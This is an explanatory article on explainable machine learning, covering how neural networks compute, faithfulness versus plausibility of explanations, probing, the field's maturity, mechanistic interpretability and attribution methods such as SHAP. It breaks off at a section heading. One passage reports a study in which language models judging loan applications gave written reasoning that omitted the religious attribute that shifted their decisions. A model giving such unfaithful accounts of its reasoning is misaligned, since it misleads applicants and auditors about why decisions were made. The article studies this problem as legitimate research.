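# Explainable machine learning: whether it is an established field, and how far neural networks can be explained

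## What it means to explain a neural network

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that help people understand how a machine-learning model behaves and why it produces its outputs. A machine-learning model is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from data rather than from a programmer. Much of the research concerns neural networks, the kind of model behind chatbots and image recognition. Their makers can inspect every number in them, but nobody can explain in ordinary terms how a large network produces most of its outputs. Researchers disagree about how far neural networks can be explained and whether XAI is an established field.

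### Weights, activations and training

A bank might use a neural network to decide on loans. An applicant gives her income, her existing debts, her years in her job, the payments she missed last year and her postcode. The bank turns these answers into numbers and feeds them to the network, which estimates the chance that she will repay as a number between 0 and 1. The bank lends only if the estimate is above 0.5. Hers is 0.31, so the bank refuses the loan.

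The network turns the form into a score through a large amount of simple arithmetic. It consists of layers of small units, also called neurons. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that replaces anything below zero with zero. Suppose a unit receives only income and debt, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights of −1 for income and 2 for debt. For an applicant with an income of 0.4 and debts of 0.9, the sum is −0.4 + 1.8 = 1.4, and the unit passes on 1.4. For an applicant with an income of 0.9 and debts of 0.3, the sum is −0.9 + 0.6 = −0.3, and the unit passes on 0. A unit's output for a given input is called its activation, and it changes from one applicant to the next while the weights stay the same.

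A language model, the kind of network inside a chatbot, does much the same thing with text. Josh Batson, who studies such models at the AI company Anthropic, describes the process in a podcast interview, Frazier, Batson and Patja's *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (2025). The network turns each word into a list of numbers, its units add, multiply and threshold those numbers, and it then produces a score for every word that might come next.

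Nobody at the bank chooses the weights, which typically start as random numbers. To train the network, engineers run it on old applications, compare its estimate with what each borrower went on to do, and use a standard procedure to shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this a very large number of times. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau described training as strengthening connections when the answer is right and weakening them when it is wrong, billions of times over. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that engineers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that result.

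The unit with two weights is easy to interpret because it responds to people who owe a lot and earn little. But a large network has billions of weights, and nothing in ordinary training favours units that a person could label in this way. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, describes neurons that activate in unpredictable patterns and match no concept that people use.

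In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that practitioners understand those lines. After training, practitioners also have all the weights and can compute anything about the network's internals. Yet Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who can explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights. They suspect that people lack a compact description. Three rules, which anyone can remember, are enough never to lose at noughts and crosses, but no one has found a comparable list for Go. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, similarly argue that one could in principle write out an entire language model as a single gigantic mathematical function, but that the formula would be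 useless for explaining why the model did what it did in a particular case.

### Four questions in one "why?"

When the applicant asks why the bank refused her, she could be asking any of at least four questions, and a good answer to one may not answer another.

She may be asking which inputs mattered. Perhaps the network would have returned 0.55 if she had missed no payments, while a different postcode would have barely changed the score. The bank can find this out by changing the form and running the network again, without looking inside it. This is probably the most useful thing to learn for someone who wants to reapply or contest a mistake in her record.

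An auditor might instead want to know which internal steps produced the output. The answer might describe a group of units that combine missed payments and time in the job into something like a measure of instability, and a later unit that lowers the score when that measure is high. Knowing which inputs mattered would not answer this question, because many different computations could give missed payments the same influence. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to find the internal computations that produce a trained network's behaviour, which its practitioners describe in terms of "features" and "circuits".

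An explanation can also give reasons that would justify the refusal. A loan officer might point out that the applicant's debts already take 45 percent of her income and that another loan would probably ruin her. That can be a sound reason to refuse even if it has nothing to do with what the network computed. People routinely explain one another's actions by their reasons, so they can easily mistake such a justification for an account of what caused the refusal.

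Finally, someone who asks "why?" may want to know what in training made the network this way. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, retells a medical case in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and so fewer of them had died. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. The bank could make the same mistake. Suppose that it used to require a guarantor for self-employed borrowers, and that the guarantors paid whenever the borrowers could not. The old records would make self-employed people look unusually safe, and an applicant on a salary would look riskier by comparison. Someone who studied her form and the network's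 arithmetic might discover that her salary counted against her, but to learn why, they would have to look into how the bank lent money years ago.

All four answers can be true of the same refusal. The bank makes a mistake when it answers a question the applicant did not ask, especially when she asks what caused the decision and the bank gives her a justification instead.

### Faithful explanations and understandable ones

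The bank could avoid some of this trouble by replacing the network with an interpretable model, one whose decision rule is small and explicit enough for a person to read. For example, the bank might refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income, refuse anyone else who missed more than two payments last year, and lend to the rest. The applicant can apply this rule to her own form by hand, a property that Sankaran calls simulatability. If the bank keeps its network, somebody has to supply a post-hoc explanation, which is made after training for a model that its makers did not design for people to understand.

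The boundary between the two is not sharp. A rule with 300 branches would be too long to work through with a pencil. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Their example is attention, a component of language networks that produces numbers for how much the network draws on each of the other words when it processes one word. Some researchers took these numbers for a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

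Any explanation can fail separately on faithfulness or understandability. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what actually caused the output, and understandability is how well the person who receives it can follow and use it.

Suppose the bank sends the applicant a complete list of the network's weights and every activation that her form produced. The list is completely faithful, but she learns nothing from it. European law has dealt with a milder version of this problem. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score, and the customer demanded to know the logic behind it. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on the resulting judgment, whoever is responsible for such a decision must describe the procedure "actually applied" so that the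 person can understand which of their data was used and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet that standard. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* interprets the ruling as also rejecting a detailed account of every step. The court suggested showing how different personal data would have changed the result, which answers the question about inputs. The court required the explanation to be faithful as well as understandable, since a clear account of some other procedure would not describe the one actually applied.

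Suppose instead that the bank sends a letter saying that her debts are too high, when in fact her postcode caused her low score. She understands and believes the letter, pays off her debts, applies again, and is refused again. Jacovi and Goldberg call how convincing an explanation is to people its "plausibility", and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the judge had been given only the useless list of weights, he or she would at least know that the prediction was still unexplained.

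Researchers have found explanations of this kind in loan decisions, though not in a bank's own network. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, asked seven language models to judge synthetic loan applications and write out their reasoning. They varied one attribute at a time and compared the decisions. When they varied a sentence about religious affiliation across 2,500 applications, one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, the written reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of responses. In one pair with identical finances, the model called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan, but wrote that good credit outweighed the same ratio when it approved the loan.

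A single pair like that proves little, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The evidence is a small imbalance over thousands of pairs. Each piece of reasoning, read alone, looks like the work of a competent loan officer, and even careful reading would not have exposed the influence of religion without a comparison of matched applications.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Nor can faithfulness be measured by checking whether explanations improve people's decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, but they would have learned nothing about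 how the model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that no one can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. Every activation is visible, but people have to infer whether "her debts were too high" correctly summarises a billion of them. Summaries also lose information, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

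Batson makes a similar distinction in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, using an example from tennis. When Serena Williams misses a shot, the commentator says that she was distracted or that last week's injury is bothering her. Another account would describe where she stepped, how her knee gave a little, how low she swung, and which muscle fibres contracted late because they were short of glucose. The commentator's explanation makes sense to the audience, but for Batson it need not be causally correct. The other account aims to be mechanistically correct, whether or not the audience could follow it. The example also shows that one explanation can meet both aims. If she really was distracted, the commentator has given a true explanation at a coarse level of detail, which is more useful to her coach than an account of glucose in her muscles.

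Batson calls the commentator's kind of account "explainability" and the physical kind "interpretability". Jacovi and Goldberg treat the two words as synonyms, and other authors distinguish them differently. From here on, "explainability" covers every kind of explanation in XAI, faithful or not. "Interpretable" is used only in "interpretable model", meaning a model with a rule that a person can read, and "interpretability" only in "mechanistic interpretability", meaning research on a network's internal computations.

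### What a network knows and what it uses

Bau's own research is mechanistic, and he told Persuasion that it comes down to two questions: what information a network has, and what information it uses. He also uses a loan as his example. A customer asks an AI system whether it turned her down because she is a woman, and it replies that it doesn't know her gender. Developers train these systems not to show gender bias in what they write, so the system would probably give the same reply whether or not it was true.

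To check it, researchers can first ask whether the activations carry information about her gender. They commonly use a probe, a second, much simpler model trained to predict the property from the activations alone. If a very simple probe succeeds, the information is there, and "know" need mean no more than that. The probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information, so Bau tests that by intervention. Researchers change the network's internal record of her gender, keep everything else about the application the same, and see whether the decision changes. Millière and Buckner use an analogy to explain why a probe is not enough. If block letters were thrown into a pond, someone with the right instruments might work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond does nothing with the word.

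A study of mortgage decisions shows how much the two answers can differ. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of applications to Gemma 3, an open language model from Google. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was typical of white Americans in one and Black Americans in the other. The model approved 27.27 percent of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13 percent of those with Black-associated names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 in favour of the white-associated name and 10 in favour of the Black-associated one. On this evidence, the model did not use race systematically.

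Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from close to zero in the first layer to a magnitude of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 approved applications with white-associated names and added multiples of that difference to their activations, pushing them towards the pattern for Black-associated names. In some middle layers, the strongest push turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. The opposite push turned few of the refusals for applicants with Black-associated names into approvals. The effect was far weaker when they repeated the procedure with names from within one racial group, so the names' spelling alone does not explain it.

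Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing outputs is not enough, because the information about race can still change decisions. That seems right, but the push that overturned nearly all the approvals was forty times the average difference that the names produce. The experiment therefore shows how the model responds to a much stronger signal than any name on a form would supply, and the equal approval rates remain the better evidence about ordinary applications. An applicant who wants to know whether she was denied a mortgage because of her name should care most about those rates and her own form, while a regulator who has to vouch for the model after its next round of training has good reason to worry about the information about race inside it.

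## Whether explainable machine learning is an established field

An established field should meet five tests. It should have institutions, such as conferences, funders and perhaps laws that depend on its work. Its researchers should agree on definitions of their main terms and on what evidence would settle a claim. People outside research should use its products and be able to tell whether they work. Later results should build on earlier ones. The first test is the easiest to meet, since homeopathy also has journals and congresses. Explainable machine learning has plenty of institutions, but it does badly on definitions and evidence, and its record on practical use and cumulative results is mixed. Most of the evidence for this assessment comes from researchers in the field.

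### Institutions

Programs offered explanations long before neural networks became popular. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that applied several hundred if–then rules to recommend treatments for bacterial infections. When it asked for a test result, the doctor could ask why, and the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply. These explanations were easy to produce because the displayed rules were the ones that produced the advice. Even so, Karimi (2026) notes in *Position* that researchers in the 1980s already regarded explainability as important and ill defined.

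A neural network has no such list of rules to display. *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), a study for the French data protection authority, analysed more than 16,000 publications and found that the vocabulary of "explainability" took off in 2016. It links this rise to Explainable AI, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, which wanted people to be able to understand and trust opaque systems in critical uses, particularly military ones. The study dates the programme's launch to 2015. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates it to 2016 and adds that the programme made post-hoc explanation the main focus of XAI and interpretable models an afterthought.

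BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language networks, has run since 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, added an interpretability track in 2020. The World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence has met every year since 2023.

The law added to the demand. The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and the judgment about the Austrian mobile contract is based on it. The European Commission has since proposed amendments to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes these as still under negotiation.

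Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, while Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. The bank's applicant could therefore invoke Article 86 even if a loan officer had signed the refusal.

The date from which she could do so is less certain. Agent Liability EU gives 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that an amendment adopted that summer left the Act's general date of application unchanged. But Article 86 covers only certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the amendment postponed the obligations for those systems to December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among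 these systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed obligations, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. A lender might still argue that nobody can claim an explanation of a "high-risk system" before the rules for such systems apply.

Berkouk and colleagues suspect that this outside demand has shaped the research. Nearly 60 percent of the 100 most cited XAI authors had published nothing on deep learning before they took up XAI, and only ten of the 100 most cited authors in AI generally appear in the XAI collection. They propose that XAI shields the people who build the models from criticism by regulators and the public, while those people carry on as before. They offer this as a hypothesis and stress that nobody need intend it. The citation figures show that leading XAI authors and leading AI authors are largely separate groups, but not why. Doctors, for example,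 might have moved into XAI because they had to decide whether to rely on opaque models.

### Definitions

Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, set out 28 open problems and see researchers' willingness to debate the field's usefulness as a sign of its maturity. They also concede that XAI researchers have not explicitly agreed on what many of their terms mean. In their list of the aspects of a system that might be explained, they regard only the distinction between a single prediction and the whole model as generally accepted.

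The most systematic evidence on definitions comes from *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which analysed papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. The researchers searched abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and the corresponding nouns, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that claimed to be mainly about explaining machine-learning models. The model then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 remaining papers. By its count, 77 percent proposed a new method as their main contribution, and 11 percent formally defined what they were trying to achieve.

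The questions were only about what the papers claimed, because Moshkovitz and colleagues did not trust a language model to judge whether a method really explains anything. To check the model's answers, they answered 25 randomly chosen pairs of paper and question by hand, and agreed with the model on 22 of them.

This check is weak because its result is consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent, and 25 answers spread over 20 questions show almost nothing about any single question. Errors on this scale would not change the impression that new methods dominate, but they could completely change the figure for definitions. If the model missed a definition in 12 percent of all the papers, the real share would be 23 percent, about twice the reported figure. If it wrongly reported definitions equally often, the real share could be close to zero.

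The question about definitions was also strict, since only a mathematical definition counted. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves say that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical, as long as it specifies what the explanation is about and whom it is for. A paper that specified both in plain English would have counted as having no definition.

The sample also misses the most recent work. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe it as covering 2023 and 2024, although their breakdown by conference includes ICLR 2025. It is broader than their argument, too. They mainly criticise post-hoc explanation, but the language model classed only a quarter of the papers as primarily about post-hoc explanation, and half as primarily about models that are interpretable by construction. They did repeat the analysis on 79 papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and 108 from ACL, all from 2025.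 Formal definitions were even rarer there, appearing in none of the CVPR papers and about 4 percent of the ACL papers.

Precise definitions are possible in XAI. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would have altered the output, so the applicant might learn that she would have got the loan if she had missed no payments. Once people agree on how to measure the size of a change, anyone can check this claim by running the network, or refute it by finding a smaller change that also works. Moshkovitz and colleagues present this kind of explanation as a model for the rest of XAI. Researchers have no comparable definition of a "concept" inside a network, even though concept-based explanations were the most common topic in the sample, at 31 percent.

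### Standards of evidence

Fifty-six percent of the papers claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful, but they did not all use the same test. Some researchers scramble the network's weights and check that the explanation changes. Others alter the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and watch the output, or retrain the network without those inputs. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so two careful researchers can reach opposite conclusions about whether it is faithful. About 17 percent of the papers proposed a new metric, which gives researchers another option but doesn't help them decide which metric to trust.

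Only 11 percent included a study with human users, though the share was nearly 20 percent among papers from CVPR and ACL. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at conferences on human–computer interaction, which they did not include. They suspect that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because such studies are slow and expensive.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 people about a recent project in which they had used or studied explanation methods. Nine had used only interpretable models, so the main results concern the other 34. Fifteen of the 34 had checked explanations against expert knowledge, 12 had used a quantitative metric, and four had run a user study. Eight had not checked whether the explanations were correct, and five of those believed them because they matched what they expected. When asked about difficulties, 15 people said they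 did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

The most common check was to compare explanations with expert knowledge, but this is risky. If the bank showed an experienced loan officer its letter attributing the refusal to the applicant's debts, the officer would probably accept the explanation, because high debts are a common reason to refuse a loan. The officer could not tell that the network had used the applicant's postcode.

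### Use in practice

Nonetheless, 15 of the 34 people in the survey said that explanations had helped significantly with their goals, and 11 said moderately. Only one said that they had not helped at all. The most common goals were understanding patterns in data and increasing trust (20 people each), followed by debugging (18). Only three people mentioned compliance with regulations, surprisingly few given how much of the demand for XAI comes from the law.

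These answers fit poorly with the paper's opening claim that explanations rarely influence real workflows. Moshkovitz and colleagues advise caution about the answers, because satisfied users may have been more willing to respond, and because earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The sample is also small and mostly academic, with 24 of the 34 people working at universities and six in industry, so it is weak evidence about banks or hospitals. The nine people who had used only interpretable models were happier still, with seven reporting significant help and two moderate help, but that group is too small for a serious comparison.

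Many practitioners probably benefit from these methods but cannot say how much. They also choose methods rather casually. The 34 people named 40 different methods. Eighteen gave ease of implementation or good documentation as a reason for their choice, 16 gave popularity, and ten gave rigorous research.

In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026), one of the paper's lead authors recalls that the project grew out of a 2023 workshop. He and the other organisers had asked for applications of XAI and received surprisingly few, although he liked a paper that used it to improve the manufacture of solar cells. They ran the survey partly to find out whether companies were using XAI successfully in private, but only six respondents came from industry, too few to settle the question.

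Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should put definitions, evaluation and practical use ahead of new methods, except in research on networks' internals that aims only at scientific understanding. Among the objections they discuss is that existing methods may be so flawed that researchers should discard them rather than build foundations for them. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and tests, which any replacement would also need. Another objection is that a practitioner with a deadline might prefer a rough tool now to a rigorous framework in several years. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that this is often reasonable, but expect well-founded research to achieve more in the long run.

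The most interesting objection to Moshkovitz and colleagues is that XAI might mature as deep learning did, with engineers finding methods that work long before anyone can explain why. They answer that deep learning engineers could see predictions getting more accurate on shared benchmarks, whereas XAI researchers have no clear signal of progress. This is a good answer, but it is a better argument for benchmarks than for formal definitions, since deep learning made enormous progress without a definition of intelligence.

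### Two other diagnoses

Afroogh and colleagues think that reform will not be enough and call for a change of paradigm. They criticise post-hoc explanations intended to win the trust of end users, which they take to have been DARPA's main goal. They argue that such explanations make people rely more on an AI system whether it is right or wrong, and that developers have benefited more than the end users the programme was meant to help. They cite a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians received a biased model's predictions with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias. The explanations failed as a safeguard, but the fall doesn't show that they did any harm themselves, because the biased predictions could have caused it.

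Afroogh and colleagues attribute these failures to a paradox in which a detailed explanation of a complex network overwhelms its readers and a simple one misrepresents the network. They conclude that XAI cannot deliver explanations that are both truthful and useful.

They also argue that XAI leads people to confuse facts about a model with facts about the world. If a method shows that age affected a loan model's predictions, people may conclude that age makes borrowers default. But a model can use a variable unrelated to default to correct for its influence on other variables. For example, older applicants tend to have longer credit histories, so a model might use age to measure whether an applicant's history is long for her age. The finding that age mattered would then describe the model accurately but mislead people about borrowers.

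The warning about the model and the world is sound, but the paradox is overstated. Afroogh and colleagues define XAI as the use of a second, approximate model or a measure of how important each variable is. They add that if a second model matched the original completely, the original would be interpretable and nobody would need XAI. Under this definition, a second model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. But the bank does not need a second model to tell the applicant that her score would have been 0.55 with no missed payments. It can change her form and run the network again. This explanation is true and easy to understand, even though it leaves out most of what the network did.

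Afroogh and colleagues want experts to verify and certify what AI systems produce, instead of giving users explanations. They compare this to acetaminophen, which doctors have prescribed safely for decades on the strength of clinical trials, without fully understanding how it works. They would continue research on models' internals, provided that nobody presents its results as explanations of the world. This is sensible advice for a hospital choosing a diagnostic system, but it does much less for a woman whose bank refused her a loan. Even if experts certified that the network is usually right, she still wouldn't know whether it was right about her, and European law entitles her to ask.

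Karimi, one of that paper's nearly 50 authors, gives a different diagnosis in a paper of his own. Many researchers blame the disputes in XAI on the lack of a ground truth, a correct explanation against which to check all the others. Karimi argues that the causal model of whatever system the question is about is that ground truth.

A causal model consists of variables, an equation for how each variable depends on its direct causes, and probabilities for the outside influences that the model doesn't explain. Researchers can use it to answer three kinds of question. An observational question is, for example, how often the bank refuses people who have missed no payments. An interventional question is how often it would refuse people if someone set everyone's missed payments to zero, which researchers write as P(refused | do(missed payments = 0)). These two answers can differ because people who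 never miss a payment also tend to have higher incomes. A counterfactual question is whether a particular applicant who was refused would have got the loan if she had missed no payments. To answer it, researchers work out her circumstances from what actually happened, set her missed payments to zero, and recalculate everything that depends on them.

The usefulness of a causal model depends on which system it describes. Suppose the applicant asks how she could get the loan, and the bank finds that a higher income, with everything else on the form unchanged, would raise her score from 0.31 to 0.52. She finds a better-paid job, but because she has only just started it, her time in her current job falls to zero and her new score is 0.44. The bank's advice was useless to her, even though it described the network accurately. To advise her well, the bank would have needed a causal model of how changes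 in her life affect the numbers on the form.

Karimi divides the questions that XAI researchers try to answer into six, two each about the data, the model and its decisions, and states two theorems about them. The first is that anyone who knew the true causal model could answer all six correctly, and the second is that anyone who relied on a different causal model would get at least one wrong. The proof of the second theorem assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. Karimi also defines a correct answer as the one that the true model gives, so the theorem follows almost immediately from the assumption.

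He presents the theorems as an ideal, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which people can approximate but never obtain. He admits that he has replaced one hard problem with another. Hidden common causes can make two variables look like cause and effect when neither affects the other, and several causal models may fit even unlimited data equally well. He also discusses the objection that people often reason about objects and forces in ways that are hard to express as equations between variables.

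Questions about the network itself are difficult for a different reason. Researchers already have its exact causal model, the weights and units, but as Lillicrap and Kording pointed out, this is not enough to explain what the network does. Karimi agrees that people need a much shorter causal model in terms they understand, and accepts that no single choice of variables is right for everyone. His proposal therefore gives researchers a good way to test an explanation, by intervening and checking whether the predicted change occurs, but doesn't tell them which of many possible explanations to look for.

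### Whether results accumulate

There is some evidence that XAI researchers build on one another's work. In the analysis by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 74 percent of papers claimed to compare their results with existing methods. But Berkouk and colleagues found that literature reviews make up at least five times as large a share of publications in XAI as in comparable areas of computer science. The reviews are meant to organize the methods, but each classifies them differently. Berkouk and colleagues contrast this with research on fairness in algorithms, where proofs that some goals are incompatible changed the questions people asked. In their view, similar proofs about the limits of explanation methods have had little effect on XAI.

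Srinivas thinks XAI lacks an equivalent of ImageNet, an image-classification contest that computer-vision researchers accepted as the measure of progress in their field. He therefore isn't sure whether XAI has made meaningful progress, although he attributes some of its problems to the field being young.

Two communities that study language models have also been slow to take up each other's results. The older one is part of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Saphra and Wiegreffe, whose earlier work belongs to this community, trace it to about 2016. Its members trained probes on activations, studied attention, and looked for individual neurons that respond to grammar or sentiment.

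The newer community began by studying image models. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in 2020 in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers. The standard explanation of an image classifier was then a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most. Confidence in these maps was falling, and Olah wanted to distinguish them from the search for circuits. A circuit is a set of internal parts and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. Criticism of saliency maps therefore helped to start a new line of research. Some of the researchers then moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models, where the older community had been pursuing similar goals for years.

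Many who joined the newer community came from outside language processing or outside machine learning, often because they feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums, and some opposed formal publication because they thought it might speed up dangerous capabilities. Many researchers in the older community didn't know the newer one was growing. When the two groups noticed each other, the older community's researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing probes and ignoring five years of relevant papers.

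Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people now use "mechanistic" in four ways. It can describe research that identifies the causal steps between a network's input and output, any research on a network's internals, any work by the newer community, or all interpretability research. The last of these uses spread partly because the label attracted students and funders. Sometimes the label depended more on who did the work than on how they did it. For example, one popular guide classified a technique for altering activations as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited with the technique.

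The research itself can still be good. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the two communities now do much the same work, and they note that researchers from the older one often speak at the newer one's meetings. However, the older community has struggled to attract researchers from the newer one to its own conferences and workshops. Either group duplicates work when it rediscovers a result the other has already published.

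### Whether mechanistic interpretability has a paradigm

Researchers often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In Kuhn's account, the members of a mature science share a paradigm, which consists of their concepts, methods, and standards for what counts as a contribution. Before a science has its first paradigm, rival schools argue about the fundamentals. Once it has one, its members mostly solve puzzles within it. When too many results do not fit, the science enters a crisis, which may end with a new paradigm.

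Some researchers think this description has never fit mechanistic interpretability. They argue that it inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, an older tradition that used artificial networks to model the mind. The idea that a network represents things by patterns spread over many units comes from these fields, as do many of the methods. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel looked for the stimuli that made individual cells in a cat's visual cortex respond, and researchers now search for the inputs that most strongly activate an artificial unit. Researchers in both fields also disable parts of a network to find out what those parts do. The standards for what counts as a finding are similar too, since neuroscientists have reported a neuron that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston, and AI researchers have reported an artificial neuron that responded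 to Donald Trump.

On this view, mechanistic interpretability has already been through the kind of crisis Kuhn described. Until about 2021, many researchers treated the neuron as the natural unit of explanation, but they kept finding neurons that responded to several unrelated things. They came to suspect that networks represent more features (properties of the input) than they have neurons. From 2022 they studied this idea closely and adopted sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders led to a second crisis in 2025.

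Critics find the comparison with neuroscience superficial. Scientists of every kind disable something to see what changes, so sharing this method doesn't show that two sciences share a paradigm. Many of the inherited ideas also date from a period when psychology, neuroscience and AI were hardly separate subjects. Other critics object that this history leaves out the rest of XAI, where researchers had already encountered some of the same problems. Many people who call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic" mean only that it has no good paradigm yet, and those who reject the term can agree with that. Some who reject it also concede that the term may well apply if one sees the subject as a branch of machine learning instead of neuroscience.

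Much of the disagreement is therefore about the meaning of a word. The rest is about whether shared ideas and tools are enough for a paradigm. Neurons that respond to unrelated things troubled researchers only because they shared expectations about neurons, and this is real evidence for a paradigm. But Kuhn also gave a central place to exemplary solutions, the solved problems that students learn to imitate, and these require researchers to agree on when a problem is solved. Researchers still disagree about exactly what a feature is, so two of them can look at the same output of a sparse autoencoder and reasonably disagree about whether the autoencoder has found one.

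## Explaining an output by its inputs

A feature attribution method gives each of a network's inputs a number for its contribution to one output. The "features" here are the inputs themselves, such as an applicant's income or a single pixel of a photograph, and they are simpler than the features researchers look for inside networks. Researchers can use such a method without agreeing on what the network represents internally, but they have to decide what "contribution" means, and most of the problems with these methods come from that decision.

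### How attribution methods work

One way to measure an input's influence is to compute the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If raising the applicant's income by 0.01 raises her score by 0.002, the gradient for income is about 0.2. For an image classifier, researchers compute a gradient for every pixel and display the results as a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the output most.

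LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) uses larger changes. It creates many randomly altered copies of the form, runs the network on each, and fits a linear formula that predicts the network's scores from the altered inputs. Copies closer to the original form count for more in the fit. The weights in the formula are the explanation. A weight of 0.3 for income means that the score rises by about 0.3 per unit of income among forms like hers. The explanation is accurate only if the network is almost linear in the neighbourhood of the original form, and the user has to choose how large that neighbourhood is.

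SHAP removes inputs altogether. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. In SHAP, the participants are the inputs and the proceeds are the score. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) calls Shapley values the de facto standard for feature attribution.

The network can't run on a form with an empty box, so "removing" an input means filling its box with other values. Let S be the set of inputs that keep the applicant's real values. SHAP fills the other boxes with values from background data, such as past applications, runs the network many times, and averages the scores. Call this average v(S). If the form has d inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

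φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in the average score when input i gets its real value back. The first is a weight. If someone restored the inputs one at a time in a random order, it would be the probability that exactly the inputs in S came before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that input i makes over all possible orders.

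The values for all the inputs add up to the applicant's score minus the average score in the background data. If that average is 0.50, her values add up to 0.31 − 0.50 = −0.19. An input that never changes v gets zero, and two inputs that always have the same effect get equal values. A form with 20 inputs has more than a million possible sets, so a common version called KernelSHAP computes v for only a sample of them and fits an additive formula to the results.

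The choice of background data also matters. The bank could fill an empty box with zero, the average, or the answers of randomly chosen applicants. Random answers can produce impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in a job. The bank could instead draw only on applicants who resemble her in the remaining answers, but her postcode might then get a large value because it predicts income, even if the network ignores postcodes. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight versions of Shapley values that differ in choices like these.

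### Two rules with the same Shapley values

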